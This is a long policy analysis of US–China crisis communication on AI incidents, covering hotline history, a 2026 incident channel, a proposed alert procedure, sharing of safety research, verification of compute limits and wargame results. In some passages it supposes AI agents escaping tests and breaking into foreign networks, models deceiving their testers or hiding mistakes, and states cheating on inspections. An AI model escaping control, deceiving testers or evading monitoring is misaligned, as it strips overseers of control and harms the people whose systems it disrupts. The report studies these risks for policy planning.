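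Washington and Beijing have had less success. They set up a telephone line between their presidents in 1998. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States said the bombing was a mistake caused by bad maps. China's president, Jiang Zemin, did not speak to Bill Clinton for about a week, and many people in China still think the bombing was deliberate.

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but he had trouble getting anyone to take his calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, and the governments never agreed on which pilot caused the collision.

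In that case everyone knew within hours which aircraft were involved, and the delay came mostly from politics. A faster line might have spared the Americans some uncertainty about the crew, but Chinese leaders would still have needed time to agree on what to demand. After an AI incident, the two governments would face the same political delay and would also have to work out the technical cause.

The two defence ministries opened a telephone link of their own in 2008. Officials usually arrange calls on it in advance, so it works better for planned conversations than for emergencies. Kurt Campbell, then in charge of Asia policy at the White House, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room when Americans tried to use it.

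China's clearest refusal to talk came during the 2023 balloon crisis. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. That day the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Its defence ministry later said shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

China called the balloon a civilian weather craft that had drifted off course. American officials called it a spy balloon, but later said that it had not collected intelligence while over the United States and that winds might have blown it there. It may therefore have been a spy balloon that drifted over the country by accident. An AI incident could also combine spying with an accident, for example if a government built an agent to map foreign power grids and the agent switched one off without orders.

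Military contacts have sometimes calmed fears, though. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, saw intelligence suggesting that Chinese leaders expected an American attack. He called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, whom he had spoken to before, and told him that none was coming. Nobody can prove that the call prevented anything, but it shows that Chinese officers will sometimes answer, at least when the caller offers reassurance rather than demanding an explanation.

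### The incident channel of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported his remarks and noted that Xinhua's account mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

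Less than a week later, both governments announced an agreement after Xi's state visit. The seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the two sides "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI", according to the passages in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Neither text explains how the channel would work.

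The two governments seem to have agreed to have a channel and left the details for later. On 3 October, a week after the announcement, Brown reported that Bessent still "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. He said that the September talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents as well as cyber and biological threats from non-state actors. He also thought that the Kimi incident had helped convince Chinese officials of how powerful their own models were.

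On 10 November, Bessent said the channel would be direct and the governments would use it to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times. EconoTimes adds that each government would swiftly notify the other about incidents involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert.

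| Question | Published answer |
|---|---|
| Who answers? | None |
| What must a government report? | "Serious" incidents involving its own models, according to Bessent, but no definition |
| How fast? | Swiftly, with no deadline |
| What happens after an alert? | None |

The Chinese summary of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November promised more cooperation on AI, as China Money Network reported, but contained no terms for the channel. As of early December, neither government had published any terms or announced that the channel was working. They may have agreed on more in private, and would have good reasons to keep telephone numbers and some technical details secret. But AI companies need to know the reporting threshold, because they will usually be the first to discover that one of their agents has escaped.

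Bessent describes the channel as a way to warn the other government, not to ask it questions. In the Chinese version of the Hugging Face break-in, Washington might not yet know that anything was wrong, so it could not send a warning. Beijing would need to ask and get a prompt answer. Bessent also wants the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, so he would presumably welcome questions, but neither government's September text provides for them.

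According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so either might still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The two countries' armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The AI talks are run separately by two economic officials, Bessent and He. A Chinese general who sees an intrusion into a missile warning network will call other officers, but the American who knows that it came from a runaway test may be on the AI channel. Staff on the two channels would need standing orders to inform each other at once.

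Both governments seem to want the channel to work. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that both were motivated to manage a cross-border crisis effectively, and that China worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that other countries might copy the mechanism. Some may need to, since an escaped agent could easily run on machines in Malaysia or enter a government computer in Australia, and neither country is part of the US–China channel.

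### How one alert could work

The design below is for a hypothetical case in which an American developer discovers that its agents have left a test and entered a Chinese port's computers. The design is only an illustration, and its times are invented. It borrows written messages and regular tests from the Moscow line, and early warnings from the 1971 agreement.

1. **The developer reports, within one hour.** It calls a government desk that is open day and night. It doesn't wait to find out why the agents escaped, because the duty to report depends only on where they are.

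2. **The duty officer applies a threshold, within 30 minutes.** A suitable one might be that an AI system has entered computers in the other country and that nobody responsible for it authorised this. If the incident meets the threshold, the officer sends the alert without asking the White House, where a decision could take all night.

3. **The Chinese desk receives a short form in both languages.** It gives the time of discovery, the kind of computers affected, the network addresses to block, whether the agents are still running and when the next message will come. It has no space for blame, or for how the agents got in.

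4. **A Chinese officer acknowledges it, within 15 minutes.** This means only that a person has read the form, so the officer needs no permission. The officer then sends the addresses to the port's engineers and tells the armed forces that there may be an innocent explanation.

5. **The developer shuts the agents down at an announced time.** The port's engineers watch what happens. If the intrusion continues, either some copies of the agents have escaped the shutdown or somebody else is attacking the port as well, and both governments learn this early.

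6. **Engineers from both countries talk the next day.** They compare records, and the American government sends a written account within a month.

The port's engineers might also discover the intrusion first. The Chinese desk would then send the same form as a question, and the American desk would have two hours to reply that it knew of an accident that could explain the intrusion, knew of none, or was still checking. These answers concern only accidents, so neither government would have to confirm or deny an intelligence operation. If the American desk knew of none, Beijing should keep looking for an attacker, which could still be the United States.

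The desks should exchange test messages every day. If one side stopped replying during a political quarrel, the other would find out before an emergency. They should also have a link that does not depend on the public internet, to address the worry about compromised networks that came up in the RAND exercise.

Most of this would cost little compared with a data centre. The second step may be the hardest, because each president would have to let a fairly junior official tell a rival about a domestic failure before the president had heard of it.

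### Would it work when relations are bad?

Judging by 1999, 2001 and 2023, Chinese officials would quite likely leave some calls unanswered. They stayed silent in those years partly because junior officials could not speak before their leaders had agreed on a position, and partly because refusing a call was a way to show anger. Chinese officers have also argued that crisis lines encourage more American patrols near China by making them safer.

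The seat-belt argument, that crisis channels encourage risk-taking, is weaker for AI accidents, since neither government gains anything by letting its own AI agents escape. Using written alerts also solves part of the problem. In 2023 the Pentagon needed China's defence minister to take a call, but a written alert can arrive whether or not the receiver wants to talk. An acknowledgement that carries no political meaning should be easier to give than a call between ministers.

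None of this helps much if the government responsible for the accident stays silent. If a Chinese AI agent shut down an American hospital network, Chinese officials might be as reluctant to explain as they were about the balloon. American officials would then have to decide what the silence meant, and after such a poor record they would be wrong to treat it as proof of guilt.

A government could also attack its rival and then falsely report an accident to make the victim hesitate. The more easily an attacker could have sent the same alert, the less it should persuade the victim that the event was an accident.

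As an invented example, suppose American officials think there is a 75% chance that an intrusion was a Chinese attack and a 25% chance that it was an accident. They expect China to report a real accident 80% of the time. The table shows how far an accident report should change their minds.

| Chance that an attacker would send the same report | Chance of an accident after the report |
|---|---|
| 80% | 25% |
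| 20% | 57% |
| 5% | 84% |

The report in the first row is worthless because an attacker would be just as likely to send it, while the one in the last row contains something an attacker would struggle to fake. Stopping the agents on time is not enough, since an attacker could also stop its own attack. Test records from before the intrusion would be better evidence. Each day, developers could give an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of their test records, a short code that changes if anyone later edits them. After an accident, they could show that the test had existed before the intrusion and that nobody had edited its records.

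A determined government could still stage a test in advance, but it would need a developer's help and would risk exposure by anyone who knew. It would also find it harder to be believed the next time one of its agents really escaped. The receiver should keep up its defences even after an alert, because blocking addresses and isolating computers do little harm if the report is true and limit the damage if it is false.

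The most serious objection for the sender is that alerts reveal weaknesses. A rival that receives a report of agents escaping from a well-guarded test learns that the developer's security failed and that its model is very capable. In the race models, a close competitor can speed up when it learns what its rival's systems can do. The victim also learns which of its computers are vulnerable, and may repair a flaw that the sender's own spies were using.

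Kyle Chan suggested, in remarks reported by EconoTimes, that cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. The form follows that advice. The port's engineers need the addresses and the timing to stop the intrusion, but they don't need the model's test scores or an account of how it got past its safeguards. Some of this information tends to come out anyway, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in, and a rival that reads about the escape weeks later will wonder why nobody warned it.

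Secrecy would be much harder to overcome if the agents belonged to an intelligence agency or the armed forces. A government might then prefer to let its rival blame a criminal group, and having a form designed for commercial accidents would not change that. Incidents involving such agents could also bring the two countries closest to war, so the military memorandum would have to cover them.

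## Can rivals work together on misaligned AI?

The incident channel is for use after an AI system has got out of control. The two governments could also help each other prevent that. Their interests overlap here more than on most subjects, since an escaped system would endanger both countries.

The two countries' interests overlap only in preventing severe failures. If a Chinese model just embarrasses its developer, for example by deleting a customer's files, American competitors gain. Unfortunately, the knowledge that prevents severe failures often prevents embarrassing ones too. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people rate highly. This training makes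 a model both safer and a better product.

Suppose, with invented figures, that sharing an American discovery with China would cut the chance of China losing control of a powerful system from 10% to 6%. If that disaster would be a loss of 100 for the United States, sharing would reduce its expected loss by 4. But sharing would also improve Chinese models, raising the chance that China wins the AI race by five percentage points. If American leaders count a Chinese win as a loss of 60, that adds 3 to the expected loss, so they should share. If they count it as a loss of 100, that adds 5, so they should keep the discovery to themselves. Better relations would make sharing more attractive by reducing the loss they expect from a Chinese win.

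### The agenda of the 2026 dialogue

The White House says the two countries created the AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent was more specific in his November speech, naming tests of advanced models before release and human command of the technology. Neither topic is explicitly about misalignment, but developers would hope to catch a misaligned model in those tests.

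The American agenda seems to have grown during the year. In May Bessent presented the talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and by October he said officials had also discussed uncontrolled agents. Some Chinese experts had wanted to discuss such agents from the start. Around the time of the May summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed that the two countries jointly assess cross-border risks, including loss of control over AI agents, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which its cybersecurity standards committee revised in September 2025, also covers loss of control and grades risks by severity. Asia Society considers it a natural starting point for technical talks.

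The governments disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that on 28 September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. This disagreement need not prevent the two governments from exchanging testing methods, but it would matter if they ever wanted other countries to adopt what they had agreed.

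### Who leads the delegations

Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the September talks in New York, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was also on the American side, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Neither government seems to have named a separate head for the AI dialogue, which remains part of their trade consultations.

This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leaders who meet often, but also exposes it to quarrels over tariffs. He's responsibilities are finance, domestic commerce and trade with the United States. Asia Society says that China's commerce and foreign ministries can take part in talks but can't bring the country's military, security and industrial agencies into line.

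In July there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, who is in effect Xi's chief of staff. He also sits on the Party commission that oversees China's internet regulator, which must approve generative AI services before their release. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that he would make the first meeting more political. But he could also take a warning about a dangerous model straight to Xi, which few Chinese engineers could do.

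The technical experts don't match up well either. The nearest Chinese counterpart to CAISI, the American testing centre, is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes, some of which test models. One prominent member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the American Entity List, which would make its participation awkward. Asia Society suggests watching whether Zeng Yi, a respected safety researcher who runs a government-linked institute in Beijing, joins the Chinese team.

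Even well-matched experts would have trouble testing each other's models. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system's safety properly without access to it, and many people in Washington see this as a request for American technology. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. So the experts will probably have to discuss methods without trying them on each other's best models.

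The dialogue has produced little so far to help control a misaligned system. The September session led quickly to the agreement on an incident channel, while the presidents reached the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Even if the November round took place, neither government had published a shared testing method or a joint finding by early December. It is too early to call this a failure, since Asia Society expected the process to take at least one to two years and to reach the issue of loss of control only in the most optimistic case.

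### Which research is safe to share

Bucknall and his colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, assess possible areas of cooperation against four risks:

- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

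| Area | Example | Main concern | Verdict of Bucknall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Proving how much compute a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Less challenging |
| Protocols and best practices | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments may write standards that favour their own companies | Less challenging |
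| Shared infrastructure | Common software or computing power for safety research | The rival may use it to build stronger models | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help make a weapon | The tests may reveal what a country knows about weapons | More challenging |

Verification research suits cooperation between rivals because it mostly confirms claims a developer has already made. A method for proving how much compute a developer used doesn't make anyone's model better. A rival might still hide a flaw in the method that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and his colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. Protocols also suit cooperation because they mostly record what both countries already know.

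On the dialogue's first topic, testing models before release, officials could safely compare who runs the tests, how long they last and what happens if a model fails. Exchanging the questions they use to test whether a model can help make a pathogen would be harder, because each side would learn something about the other's biological expertise.

Bucknall and his colleagues assess the risks of cooperating in each area but not the benefits, so the safest topics may not be the most useful. A shared definition of an AI incident would help the incident channel, but it wouldn't stop a model from deceiving its testers. None of the four areas is research on why models become misaligned or how to correct them. American and Chinese academics already do some of this research together. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers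 in the field have no foreign co-author.

### What the United States shared about nuclear safety

Rivals have faced a similar choice about whether to share nuclear safety technology. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating without a code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. In the 1990s it did not give the technology to China. After 2001 it gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its weapons, but again not the locks.

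*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines why the United States shared such technology with some countries and not others. He explains this largely by how complicated the technology was. The early locks were simple enough to describe without saying much about the weapon. Later ones were built so deep into the warhead that an engineer could hardly explain them without discussing its design. Transferring complicated technology usually requires scientists from both countries to work together for a long time, and to do that they need to trust each other.

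American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together in this way after the Soviet Union collapsed, mainly to secure nuclear material. American and Chinese laboratories began a smaller programme in the mid-1990s, but it ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Recipients can be suspicious too, and Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons.

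Knowledge about misaligned AI includes both kinds of technology. A warning that a certain training method teaches models to hide their mistakes takes one sentence and reveals little about how to build a better model. A full system for monitoring thousands of AI agents is more like the later locks, because to share it, engineers would have to explain how their company trains and runs those agents. The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because making a model more reliable also makes it more useful to an army or a company, whereas adding a lock to a bomb doesn't make it more powerful.

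### How to verify a limit on AI development

If neither country knows how to make its most advanced models safe, sharing knowledge won't be enough, and they may want to stop or slow development together. Inspectors would then have to confirm to each country that the other had really done so.

**Finding the large data centres** is the easiest part. Frontier training needs a great many chips, and only a few companies make them. Inspectors could compare factory and sales records with the chips they count in each building. Satellite images can show new construction, cooling equipment and power lines. Each chip and its cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

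The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a data center looks much the same from outside either way. To let a rival check what the chips are doing, the owner could keep a record of the work, and inspectors could rerun a random sample on a computer both sides trust to see whether the results match. Limiting the connections between groups of chips could also help, because it would hinder training much more than answering questions. It is hard to do this without letting inspectors copy the model.

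Inspectors searching for hidden sites would look for missing chips, unexplained electricity use and people willing to report a secret project. A small site could be hard to spot from its electricity use, since 1,000 chips need only 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Past smuggling also makes chip counts less reliable. If CNAS's median estimate for 2024 is right and inspectors failed to trace a tenth of the chips smuggled into China that year, 14,000 would be missing.

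Governments could do most of the first job now, especially if they shared sales records, but they are much less ready for the second. Bucknall and colleagues said that hardware methods for checking how compute is used were at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful about the long run in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They found that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, using features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and information from people such as whistleblowers. But many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

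Until those tools are ready, inspectors would need to spend a lot of time inside data centres, which China currently refuses to allow. China would probably distrust American monitoring chips as well. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any.

### How much trust verification leaves to the governments

Verification reduces the trust a country needs, but not to zero. Suppose American leaders think there is a 30% chance that China would try to cheat, and that inspectors would catch 80% of attempts in time. The chance of successful cheating is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If they will accept at most 3%, inspectors have to catch 90% of attempts, or relations have to improve until the chance of an attempt is 15%. Good relations and good inspections can therefore partly replace each other.

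How much risk of undetected cheating governments could accept depends partly on what a cheat could gain. A few months of secret training might matter little while AI improves slowly, but a great deal if a slightly better model could speed up the development of its successors. Governments would also have to trust that inspectors were not using their visits to spy or plan sabotage.

### A proposed treaty to stop the race to superintelligence

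*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, is one of the most detailed proposals. It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop the development of more capable general AI until it could continue safely. People could keep using existing models.

The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and monitor those above 10²². Outside estimates suggest that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times the upper limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, each of which calculates as fast as an H200, would have to be in a monitored facility.

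The threshold for monitoring is so low because a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the limit on training in 29 days, if each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. At the same speed, 16 H100s would need almost five years.

The main objection to limiting training compute is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁵ operations today, ten times the limit, and the requirement halves every year. After four years it would need about 6 × 10²³, which is below the limit. Scher and his colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes such progress possible. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find out what a mathematician is working on, and the ban would restrict a lot of ordinary science.

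The limit on chips would slow some of this research, because testing whether a new method works at large scale takes many chips. The coalition could also lower the limit over time. In November 2025, Scher and his colleagues thought that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. A year later, existing models do a growing share of AI research, and the treaty would leave those models running. If a government waits for proof of danger, the limit it would have to set may be too low to enforce.

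A milder limit can be harder to check. If the United States and China both adopted Amodei's waiting period, inspectors would need to know whether a company's engineers were using a new model to improve future ones, which is harder to establish than the size of a training run.

### Do good relations have to come first?

A government needs almost no goodwill to warn its rival about a simple danger. The United States shared the idea of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union in the same few years that the two countries came closest to war. The US or Chinese government could publish a warning about a training method now, and companies could do so without involving diplomats. One warning would not improve relations much, but it might make the other side more willing to send one in return.

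Regular exchanges between officials need somewhat better relations, because both governments have to keep taking part. In September the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the AI dialogue "integral" to a stable relationship with the United States, according to Xinhua. That gives Beijing a reason to continue the dialogue while relations are good and to suspend it in protest when they are not. Exchanges can still continue after relations worsen if the experts get to know each other.

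Joint technical work has usually begun after relations improved. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, recalls that American and Chinese scientists began to cooperate after the political opening of the early 1970s, and soon afterwards worked together on nuclear subjects. He writes that China was eager to learn and the United States was eager to resume work that the 1949 revolution had interrupted.

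Cooperation between the US and China on nuclear security has partly survived their rivalry. In 2016 the two governments opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers. But experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026 for unofficial talks.

A mutual limit on AI depends more on existing good relations than other kinds of cooperation do, and a verification experiment might help build them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the US Senate did not approve it for 16 years, partly because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988, after relations had begun to improve, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's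 test site. The two governments then agreed on stricter checks, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

An equivalent for AI would be fairly cheap. Each country could let the other's engineers try to verify a small training run in one data centre, using an old model and chips with no secrets left to protect. The hosts would secretly break the rules in some of the trials. If the visitors caught most of the violations and learned nothing sensitive, both governments would know more about whether they could enforce a limit, without first having to agree to one.

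## What scenario exercises and forecasts show

Governments can't rehearse a race to superintelligence the way engineers can rehearse a data centre inspection. Researchers instead study how leaders might behave in one by writing stories about the future, putting people through invented crises, running simulations and asking forecasters for probabilities. These methods produce different kinds of evidence.

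| Method | What researchers do | What it can be evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | Describe one possible future step by step | Whether a chain of events makes sense, and where a policy might fail |
| Tabletop exercise | Ask people to make decisions in an invented crisis | Which facts and beliefs change people's choices |
| Simulation | Let software or fixed rules play out a situation, often many times | What follows from the rules and the starting conditions |
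| Probability forecast | Put a number on an event by a certain date | How likely the event is, if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions |

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has only a 12% chance of coming true. Scenarios can still be useful for planning. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five futures, ranging from a stall in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, and recommends testing policies against several of them to find policies that work in all.

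### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

Robot Insurgency, the exercise about a huge cyberattack by AI agents, belongs to a RAND series called Day After AGI. According to Rich Girven, who wrote about the series for RAND, by autumn 2025 RAND had used nine scenarios in 52 two-hour sessions. These totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, which implies about 13 players a session. Girven says the goal is to prepare rather than to predict.

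Two Moonshots, published in October 2025 after six runs, deals most directly with US–China relations. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice depended on which danger they feared more. Those who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage also favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's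 normal procedures. All the players had heard the same intelligence about China, so officials' beliefs about AI can change their policy towards a rival even when the rival has done nothing new.

The exercise assumes that Beijing would launch a crash programme to build AGI, which many China experts doubt. It therefore can't show how likely such a programme is, but it suggests what a mistaken report of one could lead to. If the intelligence were wrong and the players who wanted to accelerate got their way, the United States would be racing against a project that didn't exist. Players knew they would have to judge whether the 12-month timetable was realistic, and they wanted the government to be better at checking such claims.

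Another scenario in the series, Cyber Surprise, gives China a sudden advantage in cyber operations. RAND ran it six times.

RAND held ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts for Viral Uplift, published in April 2026. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and private groups rush to get similar weapons. Players' advice depended on whether they thought AI made existing biological threats somewhat worse or changed them completely, whether they preferred to restrict AI models or go after particular groups, and what they thought would justify retaliation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. These would help against an accident, an attack or a natural outbreak,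 so a government could begin work on them without first deciding how hostile its rivals are.

Officials from other countries may see such crises differently. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, the players' government has funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals use for large-scale cyberattacks. A competitor then releases an equally capable open model with few safeguards.

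These officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and they wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. They also discussed whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted partners or more widely, including with possible adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, so Washington and Beijing have good reason to settle the reporting threshold for their incident channel before they need it.

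### Members of Congress against an AI agent

On 21 July 2026 CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two House committees played the US government and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the session in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.

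The scenario begins in summer 2027, when a Chinese military exercise has effectively cut Taiwan off. American intelligence sees preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would use to mobilise. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as AI systems that plan shipments. A side needed three more tokens than its opponent to win a target.

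The lawmakers first spread their defences widely, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, which it disrupted for about three to five days. When the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs, Red Kraken added attacks on the software and IT services that connect the armed forces with commercial shippers. In the last move, it attacked undefended AI logistics software to corrupt the information officials would use to direct cargo.

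The rules favour an attacker who can see the defences first. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on each target. The attacker can put five on each of four targets and win all four. This advantage is realistic, since real hackers also look for gaps, but any competent attacker, Chinese or not, would have achieved a similar result in the exercise.

CSIS goes too far in concluding that the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. A single game of three moves can't show whether Chinese officers would have chosen the same targets. It also can't show whether they would have attacked at all, since the rules gave Red Kraken little else to do. The exercise is better evidence about American defences, particularly how easily officials overlook the commercial software an army depends on.

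### The Intelligence Rising games

Players have much more freedom in Intelligence Rising, where they can spy, negotiate, nationalise companies or sign treaties. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams, which play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and what AI research to pursue, and it may keep either choice secret. A facilitator works out the results, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Another roll helps decide whether a team's version of it is safe.

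In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing its AI, fearing that the AI would end their country's independence. In a few games, someone used nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash judged a preventive attack more likely when a state already has AGI and wants to remain the only one. In these games, the attack came instead from the side that was behind, which is the threat that MAIM relies on. After years of running the games, the facilitators had become much more worried about a war over AI and had come to think that the leading powers must promise to respect each other's autonomy, whoever builds the technology first.

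Players representing companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered a team about to deploy its most advanced system the chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team cheated. Prospects were best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification. Pausing before building the most advanced systems also often prevented a catastrophe, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this may be less realistic.

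### When players raced, attacked, concealed or cooperated

| Choice | When players tended to make it | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Race | They feared falling behind China more than they feared AI | Two Moonshots |
| Race | Research was public, so every company could build on it | Intelligence Rising |
| Attack | They were behind and the leader was about to finish | Intelligence Rising |
| Attack | They thought China was behind a deadly cyberattack | Robot Insurgency |
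| Conceal | They wanted to continue research that a treaty forbade | Intelligence Rising |
| Cooperate | They feared AI more than they feared falling behind | Two Moonshots |
| Cooperate | They thought an AI agent had escaped everyone's control | Robot Insurgency |
| Cooperate | They had built trust early and could check compliance | Intelligence Rising |

Players' choices changed with what they believed about AI and with how well they could check what others were doing. Better relations could help fairly directly with checking, by making inspections and quick answers possible. They would do less to change an official's view of whether AGI brings a lasting advantage, but an official who trusts China more may see less harm in letting it gain that advantage.

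Intelligence Rising also suggests that cooperation has to begin early. When the teams negotiated under time pressure near the end, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments. Even when they signed an agreement, cyberattacks or fighting often followed.

### How far the exercises can be trusted

Some of these results come partly from the games' rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed their game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then found that governments were usually too slow. Asking each team in secret whether it wants to break a treaty may also suggest the idea. In about a third of the most recent games, the need for compute was the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan, but players who have come to discuss AI will think of chips before China's other reasons for wanting the island.

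RAND designed its scenarios to find out what the government would need in an emergency, so they begin with one. In two of them, the emergency is a Chinese advance. Such exercises can't show how often a year would pass without an emergency, or how often officials would settle a crisis before it reached the president's advisers.

The choice of players also matters. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so, and the groups mostly joined through word of mouth. Many of these players would already have heard the argument that AI races lead to disaster. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. The only game in Asia was in Singapore.

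The evidence from these exercises is weakest on the Chinese side. In RAND's exercises, players act as American officials, and CSIS used software to make Beijing's decisions. The players in Intelligence Rising came predominantly from the United States and Europe and were much more comfortable in Western roles. They portrayed China as at least as diligent about AI safety as the United States, but this reflects their own views of China and is very weak evidence about the Chinese government.

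Repeating an exercise more times would reduce the uncertainty due to chance. Suppose every group makes the same choice, and the groups are a fair sample of the people who might face the real decision. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the true share of such groups that would make that choice could still be as low as 61% after six runs, but no lower than 93% after 43. More runs would not correct the bias from unrepresentative players or rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also relied heavily on three facilitators' memories, because facilitators had filled in the standard record for only 17 games.

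Players also have nothing real to lose, so they may take risks with a city like Los Angeles that no president would take in reality. However, they are free from the pressure of generals, voters and exhausted colleagues, so we can't assume that real leaders would be more careful.

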